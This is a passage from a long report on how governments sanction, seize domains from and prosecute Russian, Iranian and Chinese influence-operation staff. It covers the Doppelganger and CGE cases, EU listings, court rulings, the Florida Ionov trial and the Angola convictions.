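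American officials have had direct contact with two less prominent people in the affidavit. One is the woman who registered rrn.world from a Moscow address. She received US visas in 2008, 2012, 2015 and 2019, and the FBI identified her partly by matching the phone number on her applications to RRN's Gmail account. The other is the cryptocurrency account's owner, whom the affidavit calls "Konstantin". He told US agents in a March 2024 interview that he moved money for strangers and did not know where it came from. The FBI agent withheld his full name because investigations were continuing. Neither he nor the woman is publicly known to have been charged.

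## Imposing sanctions on operators and their suppliers

Governments sanction named operators far more often than they charge them. All five people the FBI named in its Doppelganger affidavit are under sanctions. The United States listed Sergei Kiriyenko in 2021 and Ilya Gambashidze, Nikolai Tupikin and Vladimir Tabak in 2024. The EU listed Sofia Zakharova in December 2024.

### What a listing forbids, and to whom

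When OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, adds a name to its public list, the freeze applies at once and a formal notice follows. For the listings of 31 December 2024, OFAC (2025) published the notice on 6 January. It gives the legal ground for each target, along with details such as a date of birth and a Russian tax number, which banks need to tell a listed person from someone else with the same name.

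US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* explains that Americans, and anyone else in the United States, must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person and report it to OFAC. They may not give that person money, goods or services, or accept any from them, without a licence. The freeze also covers companies in which listed people together own at least 50%. Foreigners outside the United States may trade with a listed person, but they break US law if they cause an American to breach the sanctions, for example by sending a payment through a New York bank.

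EU sanctions bind EU citizens and companies everywhere, and anyone else doing business in the EU. British sanctions work much the same way. According to the British foreign ministry's *New UK sanctions target Kremlin war chest, propagandists and torturers* (FCDO, 2026), the people Britain listed that October face an asset freeze, a travel ban, disqualification as company directors and a ban on receiving trust services.

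Under the Council of the EU's 2024 decision, national authorities can release frozen money for food, rent, medicine, taxes and lawyers. A member state does not have to refuse entry to its own citizens. It can also admit a listed foreigner for court proceedings, including extradition, so a travel ban would not stop an EU country from putting a listed operator on trial.

People who deal with a listed person take on most of the legal risk. A wilful breach of US sanctions carries up to 20 years in prison. OFAC can also fine a company that did not know who its customer was, so banks and large technology firms check customers against the list. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make deliberate breaches of EU sanctions a crime.

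### What it costs someone in Moscow

Sanctions have almost no immediate effect on a caricaturist who works for the SDA, is paid in roubles and keeps the money in a Russian bank. The caricaturist has no Western assets to freeze, and Russian banks do not enforce Western sanctions.

That person feels the effects when trying to leave Russia or use a foreign service. EU and British travel bans rule out most of Europe, and the US orders also suspend entry to the United States for people who meet their criteria. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand remain open, but opening a bank account there may be harder because many banks outside the West also check OFAC's list. OFAC marks some entries, including Korovin's, with "secondary sanctions risk" to warn foreign banks that the United States could penalise them for handling significant business for the listed person.

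Sanctions also restrict relatives abroad. A relative in the United States can still talk to Gambashidze but would need a licence to send him money. These limits could matter more to a young translator or designer who hopes to work for an international company than to Gambashidze, who is unlikely to seek such a job.

A listing also obliges Western companies to refuse to do business with the person, including selling them web addresses, advertising and AI subscriptions. This only works if a company knows who the customer is. CheckFirst found that the SDA kept buying advertisements in the EU after its listing there, which suggests that it used false names and intermediaries to evade the ban for a long time.

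Even when companies fail to recognize a sanctioned customer, prosecutors can use the US listing as the starting point for a sanctions-based case to seize domains. Prosecutors seized the 32 Doppelganger domains less than six months after the Treasury listed the SDA.

### The US listings of March and September 2024

On 20 March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Gambashidze, Tupikin and their firms, the SDA and Structura, under Executive Order 14024, which covers harmful foreign activities by the Russian government. It accused them of providing services to that government in a foreign influence campaign that included a network of more than 60 websites imitating European media outlets and government bodies. The EU had sanctioned the SDA eight months earlier.

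The next round, on 4 September, coincided with the domain seizures and covered ten people and two entities. Six of the ten worked for RT, including its editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan. Three belonged to the hacker group RaHDit. The tenth was Tabak, the head of ANO Dialog. The two entities were ANO Dialog and its subsidiary ANO Dialog Regions.

For purchases after 4 September, prosecutors in the Doppelganger case can rely directly on the listing of ANO Dialog and no longer need to show that the work benefited Kiriyenko.

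### The Center for Geopolitical Expertise

The sanctions most concerned with AI are those the US Treasury imposed on 31 December 2024. It listed the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. It also listed an Iranian organisation for planning influence operations before the 2024 US election, which CGE had targeted too.

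According to the US Treasury, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, directed Korovin and his staff in operations aimed at the 2024 presidential election. The staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly, then published them on a network of at least 100 websites designed to look like real news outlets. A story that appeared on more than one site could seem confirmed. The CGE also manipulated a video to support baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

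According to the Treasury, the CGE built its own server for its AI tools and the material they produced because it expected foreign hosting companies to block it. GRU money helped pay for the server, the websites and the rent on the apartment where the server was kept.

This arrangement protects an operation better than the one Doppelganger used. OpenAI could close the Doppelganger accounts and give the FBI records of them. No AI company can cut off a group that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machine, or keep logs of its requests. But the group still needs web addresses, and running 100 websites without ever buying from a company within reach of American or European courts is much harder than doing without an AI company. No seizure of the CGE's domains is publicly known.

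AI takes up much of the Treasury's announcement but plays no part in the legal grounds. OFAC's notice cites four for the CGE:

| Legal basis | Ground for listing the CGE | Applied to Korovin? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13848 (2018) | Taking part in foreign interference in a US election | Yes |
| Executive Order 13694 (2015), on malicious cyber activity | Being owned or controlled by the GRU, or acting for it | No |
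| Executive Order 14024 (2021), on harmful activities by the Russian government | The same link to the GRU | Yes, as a leader of the CGE |
| Section 224 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (2017) | The same link to the GRU | No |

The link to the GRU is enough for three of the four, regardless of what the CGE published or how it wrote it. That makes the listing legally strong, but the public cannot see the evidence behind it. The Treasury published no internal documents, bank records or sworn statement, so its account is much harder to check than the FBI's account of Doppelganger.

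The EU has since made similar accusations. In July 2025 it sanctioned the CGE for disinformation operations against Ukraine and Western leaders, according to Cyprus Mail. That December it sanctioned John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) accuses him of running CopyCop, a network of fake news sites carrying AI-generated deepfakes. It also mentions reports, which it attributes to Western authorities and independent investigators, linking him to the GRU and the CGE. Some of those reports may rely on the same American intelligence, so the EU's listing is weaker confirmation than it first appears.

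### The helpers in the United States

The Treasury also says that the GRU paid "a network of U.S.-based facilitators" and that Korovin coordinated the money. These people would be within reach of American courts, unlike anyone at the CGE. The Treasury did not name or sanction them, and no arrest or charge is publicly known. Dougan is probably not one of them, since he fled to Russia in 2016.

There may be a sealed case, the helpers may have cooperated with the FBI, or prosecutors may have been unable to show that the helpers knew who was paying them. Priorities also changed five weeks after the listing, when the new attorney general disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and narrowed the use of criminal charges under FARA. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

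The 2024 listings appear to remain in force, with no removal of Gambashidze, Tupikin, Korovin or their organisations publicly known as of early December 2026. OFAC's listings have no expiry date, but each executive order depends on a national emergency that the president must renew every year. If the election order lapsed, the CGE would remain listed on its other three grounds, one of which is an act of Congress. A listed person can also apply to OFAC for removal, and one who stops the activity has a reason to do so, because the US Treasury says sanctions are meant to change behaviour, not to punish.

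### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU first sanctioned the SDA in July 2023. It used its 2014 rules for people who threaten Ukraine's territorial integrity, because it had no sanctions regime for influence operations against EU countries. It created one on 8 October 2024.

The first round of sanctions under the new regime covered 16 people and three entities, according to Cybersecurity Help's *EU adopts new sanctions in response to Russia's destabilizing actions*. The later totals below come from Cyprus Mail, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) in *Russian hybrid threats* and a second announcement, and The Brussels Times' *EU strikes at Russian propaganda tools with sanctions against hybrid operations* (2026). The figures for May and June 2025 are calculated from the totals before and after them.

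| Date | Added | Total afterwards | Among those added |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 16 people, 3 entities | 16 people, 3 entities | Sofia Zakharova |
| May 2025 | 21 people, 6 entities | 37 people, 9 entities | The hosting company Stark Industries; three German media figures |
| June 2025 | 1 person | 38 people, 9 entities | Nathalie Yamb, a social media figure |
| July 2025 | 9 people, 6 entities | 47 people, 15 entities | The CGE; the web company Tigerweb |
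| December 2025 | 12 people, 2 entities | 59 people, 17 entities | John Mark Dougan; the commentators Jacques Baud and Xavier Moreau |
| January 2026 | 6 people | 65 people, 17 entities | Television presenters; the ballet dancer Sergey Polunin |
| March 2026 | 4 people | 69 people, 17 entities | Graham Phillips, who is British, and Adrien Bocquet, who is French |
| April 2026 | 2 entities | 69 people, 19 entities | The media platform Euromore; the Russian state foundation Pravfond |

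The list also includes targets that don't work on propaganda, such as GRU hackers and a battalion accused of jamming satellite navigation. In June 2026, the EU sanctioned more people it described as propagandists, along with a bishop and an influencer living in Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates sanctions on Russia as oil shipping, drone makers, propaganda targeted*.

On 16 November 2026 ministers added 30 people and the SDA to the sanctions list. Of the 30, 24 worked for the SDA, including the editor of an internal system for monitoring news on Telegram and Andrey Perla, whom the EU calls the SDA's chief ideologue. Martin reports that the EU also formally alleged that the SDA's major foreign operations need Kiriyenko's approval. Until then, that claim had come mainly from American prosecutors and journalists.

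The other six were media figures. The EU accuses Chay Bowes, an Irish correspondent for RT, of amplifying Storm-1516, an operation that has impersonated European journalists. Aleksey Stefanov of the state news agency Sputnik received Pravfond money for Telegram channels aimed at the Baltic states. The EU also listed the television hosts Vitaliy Eliseev and Petr Marchenko, the former separatist official Daniil Bezsonov, and the military blogger Yurii Podoliaka, who it says raised more than a billion roubles (about $12 million) for Russian forces.

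### What the new rules add

The immediate effect on the SDA was small, because the earlier sanctions had already frozen its assets and barred Europeans from paying it. Martin notes that the two regimes have similar practical effects. But the newer regime fits the SDA's work better and gives ministers further options.

The EU's newer rules allow sanctions for information manipulation that harms the EU, a member state or another country. Under the 2014 rules, officials had to connect each target to the threat to Ukraine. They could do that for Doppelganger, whose main theme was the war. It would have been harder for the SDA's campaign in Armenia, where, according to The Insider, the firm reported to the Kremlin on a website that attacked the Armenian government before the June 2026 election.

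Amendments made in May 2025, which appear in the Council of the EU's consolidated text, added three powers over things and companies:

- Ministers can prohibit all transactions involving a particular physical asset, including parts of a digital network such as a server. The asset qualifies if someone used it for information manipulation on Russia's behalf, or simply if a listed organisation owns or operates it. Now that the SDA is on the list, any server it is shown to run is eligible.
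- They can prohibit business with foreign banks and cryptocurrency firms that handle payments for these activities, and with companies that give the people involved technical or operational help.
- They can ban the broadcasting of listed media outlets in the EU, including through internet providers and video platforms, and ban advertising in their programmes.

The first power is of limited use against a small operation. A ban on dealing with a server in a Moscow apartment changes little if no European was dealing with it, and an operator can copy the files to another machine in an afternoon. A ban would do more against equipment in a commercial data centre whose owner could lose European customers.

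The new listing may also last longer. The EU's Ukraine sanctions expire every six months unless all member states agree to renew them, and a peace settlement could bring pressure to drop them. The 2024 regime runs for a year at a time and also covers Russia's behaviour towards other countries, so the SDA would remain listed under it if ministers lifted the Ukraine sanctions.

### The British listings

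Britain listed the SDA and Gambashidze in October 2024, more than a year after the EU, but was then faster to sanction the firm's lower-ranking employees. When the EU added 24 employees in November 2026, Britain had already sanctioned 22 of them, according to Martin. Britain listed the CGE in December 2025.

On 13 July 2026 Britain sanctioned 24 people and entities over cyber and hybrid operations, including three senior GRU figures, in coordination with the EU. The Russian embassy in London dismissed the measures as "unlawful", according to the Straits Times' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026). On 1 October the FCDO announced sanctions on seven more people for spreading pro-Kremlin disinformation, four of them Georgian. Some had served in the authorities Russia installed in South Ossetia, a region of Georgia it occupies.

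### Hosting companies that change their names

A supplier often has more to lose from sanctions than its customer does. A propagandist in Moscow may never need a European bank, but a hosting company needs data centres, network connections and customers who pay by card.

The EU's best-known target of this kind is Stark Industries, a hosting company registered in Britain shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned the company and the two Moldovan brothers behind it, Iurie and Ivan Neculiti. It accused them of enabling Russian state-linked groups to carry out cyberattacks and influence operations.

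Stark was ready for the sanctions, news of which had leaked to the press almost two weeks earlier, and it moved much of its network to other companies, Recorded Future found. Some of its internet addresses went to a new Moldovan firm. The hosting business was renamed THE.Hosting and placed under a Dutch company called WorkTitans, so part of the infrastructure now formally belonged to a company inside the EU. Customers could keep using much the same infrastructure.

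A freeze covers anything the listed people own or control, so it still applies if they rename a company. But banks and data centres check names, and the new name is not on the list. Someone has to show that the listed people still control the new company, which can take months if it has a different registered owner. By then the operators may have moved again. Ministers could list each successor, but each listing would need another unanimous decision.

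American officials met the same tactic in a cybercrime case. The Treasury sanctioned the Russian hosting company Aeza Group in July 2025. In November it sanctioned a British company, Hypercore, which it described as a front that Aeza had used to move its infrastructure after the July sanctions.

Other suppliers are more closely tied to one customer and would gain less by changing their names. The EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025. According to Cyprus Mail, Tigerweb had itself spread pro-Russian material aimed at France and other countries. In the same round, the EU sanctioned RTRS, the state company that replaced Ukrainian broadcasting in Russian-occupied territory with channels approved by Moscow.

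### The objection that sanctions punish speech

The dispute over sanctions is about commentators who publish under their own names, some of whom are EU citizens, rather than the SDA, which few people outside Russia defend. In May 2025 the EU listed Germans under its Russia sanctions for the first time. Two of the three, Alina Lipp and Thomas Röper, live in Russia. The third, Hüseyin Doğru, is a journalist in Berlin who founded the media platform Red.

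Doğru's case shows how severe a listing can be for someone who lives in the EU. WSWS's *EU imposes professional ban on German citizen, critical journalist Hüseyin Doğru* (2025), published on a socialist website that campaigns against the sanctions, describes frozen bank accounts and a de facto ban on paid work. The rules do not mention employment, but they bar anyone in the EU from making funds available to him, including a salary. He can ask the German authorities to release money for basic needs. Germany can let him stay, but he cannot enter other EU countries.

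spiked's *The EU is unpersoning dissenters* (2026), an opinion article in a British online magazine, argues that Europeans are losing bank accounts and the right to travel without due process. A criminal court would require a defined offence, proof of intent and a chance to answer before the penalty. With sanctions, ministers decide first and the person replies afterwards. Harici's *EU upholds sanctions against journalist Hüseyin Doğru over alleged Russian ties* reports that Doğru did reply, and that EU officials rejected his request in a letter dated 1 September. He remained on the list in October 2026, according to Butylin (2026), in *ЕС продолжает “охоту на ведьм”*, a Berliner Zeitung article that a Russian state website translated.

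The EU gives reasons beyond Doğru's opinions for listing him. It alleges that Red's parent company had organisational and financial ties to Russian state media, and that Red's staff coordinated with protesters who violently occupied a German university. Doğru rejects the accusations. If the alleged ties are real, he resembles a local partner of an influence operation more than an ordinary commentator, but no trial has tested the evidence.

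The published case against some others is much thinner. The Council of the EU's December 2025 decision has only a few sentences each on Baud and Moreau. The Council calls both men mouthpieces for Russian propaganda and gives one example, the false claim that Ukraine orchestrated its own invasion to join NATO. Their entries mention no payment, instructions, false identity or fake accounts, whereas Dougan's describes fake news sites, deepfakes and apparent support from Russian intelligence.

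The difference matters because the EU's definition of information manipulation refers to intentional and coordinated behaviour. A retired Swiss colonel who repeats a conspiracy theory on pro-Russian television may well be helping the Kremlin, but if that alone counts as information manipulation, it is hard to say where the category ends. This objection is much stronger for people like Baud than for someone who secretly runs a hundred imitation newspapers.

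Governments answer that sanctions are preventive and temporary, and that nobody gets a criminal record or goes to prison for being listed. A listed person gets written reasons, can reply and can go to court. Governments also argue that criminal law is too slow for a coordinated campaign before an election and cannot reach most of the people involved.

That answer is more convincing for an operator in Moscow than for a Berlin resident like Doğru, whom German prosecutors could summon if they thought he had committed an offence. The measure is described as temporary, but if ministers renew it every year, it can last longer than many prison sentences.

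### What the European courts have decided

EU judges have mostly accepted that the EU can use sanctions to restrict propaganda. In 2017 the General Court upheld sanctions on Dmitry Kiselyov, the head of the Russian state news agency Rossiya Segodnya, for propaganda supporting Russia's actions in Ukraine. He argued that the sanctions violated his freedom of expression, but the court found the restriction justified and proportionate.

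The main precedent is *RT France v Council*, decided in July 2022. The EU had suspended RT's broadcasts five months earlier, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The General Court held that the Council had the power to do this and, given the urgency, did not have to hear RT France first. It gave weight to the Russian state's control of the channel and the channel's support for the war. It also noted that the ban was temporary and left RT's staff free to do other work, such as research and interviews.

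Dutch internet providers, which had to block the channels, then challenged the ban too. The General Court rejected their case in March 2025, as FRA's *CJEU CASE T-307/22 / Judgment* (2025) records. EU Law Live's *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda* (2025) explains the court's test, under which a limit on free expression must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a general interest and be proportionate. The judges thought the ban met all four conditions. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, adds that the companies also lacked standing to sue.

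In July 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the ban on spreading RT's content applies whether or not the activity is commercial, according to Abramovych in *Суд ЄС виніс рішення щодо розповсюдження контенту російської телекомпанії RT*. The ban therefore also covers people who redistribute the channel without earning anything from it.

These rulings do not settle the cases of independent commentators. Kiselyov ran a state agency and RT is a state broadcaster, so their link to the government was hardly in doubt. The point that RT's staff could do other work is also a weaker argument for the EU when no European employer may pay the person sanctioned. Moreau, who is French, could have tested this, but he sued too late; the basic time limit is two months. Lester (2026) reports in *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time* that the General Court dismissed his case without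 examining the accusations.

In 2022 Britain sanctioned Graham Phillips, a British commentator who makes pro-Russian videos in occupied Ukraine. In January 2024 the High Court in London accepted that the sanctions interfered with his freedom of expression but found them proportionate. Phillips had filmed an interview with a British prisoner of war, so his case involved more than opinions. The judgment does not bind EU courts.

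People who win on the facts may still remain on the list. In September 2026 the General Court annulled decisions from 2024 and 2025 that had kept the former Russian senator Oleg Tkach under sanctions, but he stayed on the list, according to Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026). Vladimir Plahotniuc, a Moldovan oligarch now serving 19 years for fraud and other crimes, also stayed on the list after winning in November. The Court of Justice confirmed that his 2023 listing was invalid, but the EU had already put him on an updated list, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026).

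The same procedure applies to people listed for propaganda, though neither man was. A judgment cancels only the decisions that the person challenged. Ministers usually renew the sanctions while the case is pending, sometimes with new reasons, so someone who wins may have to sue again over the latest renewal.

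## Bringing charges: who is indicted, who is arrested and who stands trial

Ministers can keep someone on a sanctions list even after losing to that person in court, but prosecutors who indict an operator usually can't take the case further until the operator appears. American prosecutors have still charged at least 58 foreigners over influence operations since 2018. All of them were apparently abroad at the time, and none is publicly known to have been arrested. Four Americans who worked with one of the Russians charged have stood trial, as have two Russians in Angola.

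### Charged from a distance

In February 2018 a grand jury in Washington indicted 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm. Its staff had allegedly posed as Americans on social media, bought political advertisements and persuaded real Americans to hold rallies. The indictment charged all the defendants with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and some with fraud conspiracy or identity theft as well. The staff wrote the posts themselves, years before language models could do so. One of the companies, Concord Management, sent lawyers to court, and prosecutors dropped the case against it in 2020. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who funded the agency, died in 2023. The other 12 people still seem to be at large.

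That October, prosecutors charged a fourteenth person, Elena Khusyaynova, whom they described as the chief accountant of Project Lakhta, the wider effort that included the troll farm. The complaint against her, reported in HSToday's *Russian National Charged in ‘Project Lakhta’ Operation*, extended the allegations to the 2018 midterm elections. A criminal complaint is quicker to obtain than an indictment because an agent swears to the facts and a judge approves the charge without a grand jury.

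In April 2023, prosecutors also used a complaint to charge 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, they belonged to a Beijing unit called the 912 Special Project Working Group, whose members created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites. New members received a guide to opening accounts with temporary email addresses and posting without appearing to flood a platform. The unit tracked each officer's performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without getting caught. Headquarters set the topics, which included Hong Kong, Covid-19 and the unrest after the murder of George Floyd.

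The charges concern the unit's treatment of Chinese dissidents, not its propaganda. Lawfare, an American legal publication, lists two counts of conspiracy, one to transmit interstate threats and one to commit interstate harassment. Officers allegedly sent death threats to one well-known critic and drowned out an activist's videoconference with loud music, screams and threats. The announcement does not mention AI, though Meliorator's developers were automating the same task of inventing people in bulk at about the same time.

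The false material in the 2020 US election case was more dramatic, but the charges again concerned other conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign* describes an indictment unsealed in November 2021 against Seyyed Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, contractors for an Iranian cybersecurity company. Their group allegedly took the details of more than 100,000 voters from a state's misconfigured computer system, then emailed tens of thousands of registered Democrats in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, threatening to hurt them unless they changed party and voted for Donald Trump.

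The group also sent Republican politicians and journalists a video that seemed to show someone hacking state voter websites to produce fraudulent absentee ballots. The hackers had staged it, without needing AI, by breaking into their own server with real voter data on the screen. Both men face charges of voter intimidation, sending threats and a conspiracy that includes computer fraud, and Kazemi faces two further hacking counts. The voter intimidation count is the only one specifically about voting, and it carries the lowest maximum sentence, one year.

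A second Iranian case, from September 2024, involved stolen documents but no known false statement to voters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* accuses three employees of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Masoud Jalili, Seyyed Ali Aghamiri and Yaser Balaghi, of breaking into the personal accounts of people in the Trump campaign. They allegedly sent stolen documents to three people they thought worked for Joe Biden's campaign, none of whom replied, and then offered other documents to journalists. The grand jury charged them with wire fraud, identity theft and supporting a terrorist organisation, the Revolutionary Guards. Each of the eight wire fraud counts carries up to 27 years in prison, because the law adds time for registering domain names under false details.

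The indictment closest to Doppelganger came on 4 September 2024, the same day as the Doppelganger seizures. *Justice Dept. Disrupts Russian Influence Campaign, Indicts Russian Nationals* (Pompilio, 2024) names the defendants as Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva. Both worked for RT, and the charges concern a media company in Tennessee.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, RT sent that company about $9.7 million in less than a year, nearly 90% of everything the company received. The money came through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. One transfer of $318,800 was labeled as a payment for iPhones. Kalashnikov posed as an outside editor. Afanasyeva used two invented names, Helena Shudra and Victoria Pesti, to post videos and instruct the staff.

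The company published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. After gunmen attacked a Moscow music venue in March 2024, Afanasyeva asked one of the founders to blame Ukraine and the United States. The founder replied the next day that a commentator would be "happy to cover it", according to Courthouse News. AI would probably have added little, since real people with their own followings presented the videos, and the announcement does not mention it.

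Prosecutors charged the two RT employees with conspiracy to violate FARA and conspiracy to launder money. The first charge avoids much of the difficulty of applying FARA to someone in Moscow, because the unregistered agent was the company in Tennessee. The second raises the maximum sentence from five years to 20. Both defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the case, and no arrest has become public since.

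### The Florida trial

One indictment named both operators in Russia and their local partners in the United States. In April 2023 a grand jury in Florida charged seven people over the work of Aleksandr Ionov, who runs the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia. Three were Russians (Ionov and two FSB officers, Yegor Popov and Aleksei Sukhodolov), and four were American activists. The Americans' trial opened in the same week as the announcement about RT, according to JURIST's *US Justice Department announces measures targeting Russian disinformation*.

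Three of the Americans, Omali Yeshitela, Penny Hess and Jesse Nevel, belonged to the African People's Socialist Party, which Yeshitela founded in 1972. The fourth, Augustus Romain, left it in 2018 and set up his own party. The appeal court's opinion of 5 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Augustus C. Romain, Jr* (Pryor, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they did.

Ionov invited the party to Russia in 2015, all expenses paid, and he and Hess were soon in touch almost every day. Ionov asked for a petition to the United Nations accusing the United States of genocide against African people, and wanted it online within two days. In 2016 he pledged $12,000 for a four-city protest tour and sent $7,000. Popov supplied the money that Ionov passed on. At the request of Ionov or his colleagues, the party also published articles about Russians detained in America, defended the Russian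 Olympic team and recorded a video congratulating the separatist "republic" in Donetsk.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Ionov decided that Russia was losing the information campaign and called his American contacts. Yeshitela published videos supporting Russia. Ionov then asked for protests against Meta, sent Romain banners to print, and paid for his group's flights and hotels. He wanted plenty of photographs and video for the Russian media. The activists used no AI and spoke under their own names, hiding only Ionov's role.

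The jury acquitted the three party members of acting as agents of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, the section 951 offence, but convicted all four defendants of conspiring to commit it. This split is legally possible because conspiracy requires only an agreement to commit the crime and one step towards it. It still looks odd, given how many of Ionov's requests the party members carried out, but jurors do not have to explain their verdicts. The judge sentenced the party members to 36 months' probation and Romain to 60.

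On appeal, the defendants argued that the government had prosecuted them for their political opinions. Pryor replied that section 951 applies to any act done for any foreign government, whatever the message. Such a law faces only an intermediate First Amendment test, which requires it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. The court thought that the government has such an interest in knowing who is working for a foreign state, and that a duty to notify the Attorney General is about the lightest burden possible and would have left the activists free to say everything they said.

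The defendants had a better argument, that they were allies, not agents. They had opposed American foreign policy long before they met Ionov, and they did what he asked because they agreed with him. Pryor answered that the statute covers acts under a foreign government's "direction or control", and that direction must mean something weaker than control. The court interpreted it as guidance. On that reading, people who repeatedly carry out a foreign official's plans can be agents even if they would have done the same work unasked, and their shared beliefs only explain why they joined. An appeals court in Virginia has suggested that control, at least, should resemble an employer's control over an employee.

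This gives prosecutors wide latitude. An activist who often agrees to a friendly embassy's requests might worry about what counts as guidance, especially as the court also held that defendants need not have known about the duty to notify. But the facts in this case were unusually clear. Yeshitela had told party members that Ionov's movement was an "instrument of Russian government", adding, "This does not disturb us." Prosecutors would have much less evidence against a more cautious partner.

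The jury saw messages from the absent Russians, which helped to convict the Americans. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. They make an exception for statements by a defendant's co-conspirator if the judge finds it more likely than not that the conspiracy existed, that both people belonged to it, and that the speaker made the statement during the conspiracy and to further it. Ionov's reports to the FSB officers, which agents had found in his iCloud account, qualified. When the Justice Department published the indictment, Ionov told Popov to "[t]rash the phones". He, Popov and Sukhodolov remain at large.

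### Local partners whom nobody has tried

Prosecutors seem to have had a similar opportunity with Tenet Media, the Tennessee company. Courthouse News identifies its founders as Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, who according to prosecutors knew where the money came from and helped to deceive two of their commentators about it. The sums were more than a thousand times what Ionov sent for the protest tour. But the September 2024 indictment charged neither founder, and no later charge against them seems to be public. They may have cooperated, or prosecutors may have doubted they could prove a wilful breach of FARA, which requires more than the general intent that was enough in Florida.

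Dimitri Simes, an American and Russian citizen who advised Trump's 2016 campaign and later presented a programme on Russia's Channel One, is harder to classify. Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with breaching sanctions by working for the channel, which paid him about $1 million after the United States had sanctioned it. The newsletter article *American Commentator Who Worked for Russian TV Challenges Biden-era Charges* (JBM, 2026) reports that his lawyers asked a court in 2026 to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, while Simes gave an interview from Moscow.

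Simes appeared on television under his own name, so his work was not covert like Doppelganger, but the indictment alleges that the Russian government told him how to describe the war. His lawyers rely on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which a propagandist might also use to challenge a domain seizure. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, has said that she began as a sceptic and found his arguments stronger than she expected. His main problem is the payments, because a judge could treat them as ordinary dealings with a sanctioned company without ruling on the speech question.

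### Two Russians convicted in Angola

In the clearest exception to the pattern, Angolan authorities arrested Igor Ratchin, a Russian political consultant, and Lev Lakshtanov, a translator, in August 2025, after protests over fuel prices had turned deadly. Press reports put the toll at 30 dead and more than 200 wounded, according to The Standard's *Angola resists Russia's disinformation push*.

The indictment contained 11 charges. Desert Radio's *Inside the alleged Russian operation to trigger anti-government protests in Angola* (2026), which carries a BBC investigation, reports the prosecution's allegation that the two men worked for Africa Politology, a network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group. A first team, which included Maxim Shugalei, a Wagner-linked operative under EU sanctions, had arrived in 2024, saying it would open a Russian cultural centre. Over the next year the defendants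 allegedly paid local journalists and experts more than $24,000 to place propaganda and disinformation in the Angolan media. They denied any connection to Wagner or the Russian state and said their plans for a cultural centre were genuine.

On 21 July 2026 the court sentenced Ratchin to 11 years in prison and Lakshtanov to eight. Graphic Online's *Two Russians handed down jail terms for terrorism and spying in Angola*, another BBC report, reports that the court convicted them of criminal association, espionage, terrorism and illegal retention of currency. Two Angolans stood trial with them. The court gave Amor Carlos Tomé, a sports journalist, a two-year suspended sentence and acquitted Francisco Oliveira, a political activist.

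There are good reasons to be careful with this verdict. The BBC found misspellings and apparent factual errors in the indictment, and the prosecutor refused to read it aloud at the start of a public trial. The court declined to hear several politicians the defence wanted as witnesses. Many Angolan activists reject the idea that Russians were behind the protests. allAfrica's *Angola* (2026), an analysis from before the trial, calls the espionage case a parody and says the public prosecutor had already dismissed the terrorism theory when a judge accepted it. The men may well have paid for favourable coverage, but that is very different from organising a deadly uprising. A government facing an election also has an obvious interest in blaming foreigners for unrest.

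The outcome may still change, because prosecutors appealed immediately. The Russians' lawyer told the court that he disagreed with the verdict but accepted it, though GZERO Media (2026) reports that the two men intend to appeal. No ruling on appeal is publicly known. Defence lawyers had asked for the two men to be extradited to Russia, but the BBC could not establish whether the court had agreed.

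The case is an exception, but it is only partly about an operator who travelled and got caught. Lakshtanov told the court that he had lived and worked in Angola for nearly four decades. Both men were doing work that has to be done in person, such as meeting politicians and paying journalists, whereas bot farm staff can work from their desks. None of the reporting on the case describes any use of AI.

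Chad made similar arrests in September 2024, detaining three Russians and a Belarusian it accused of running a disinformation network, The Standard reports. No trial of the four is publicly known.

### Counting the cases

The table below covers the main American cases against foreign operators since 2018, the people tried in Florida and Angola, and four operations or incidents that involved AI, whether or not anyone was charged. It counts people, not companies, and a zero means no instance is publicly known. "Arrested" includes defendants who came to court without an arrest. The table omits Steven Kramer because he had no known foreign link, and Simes because he worked openly.

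| Case | Named | Sanctioned | Charged | Arrested | Tried | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meliorator (AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doppelganger (AI) | More than 25 | More than 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Center for Geopolitical Expertise (AI) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slovak clip (AI, no proven state link) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
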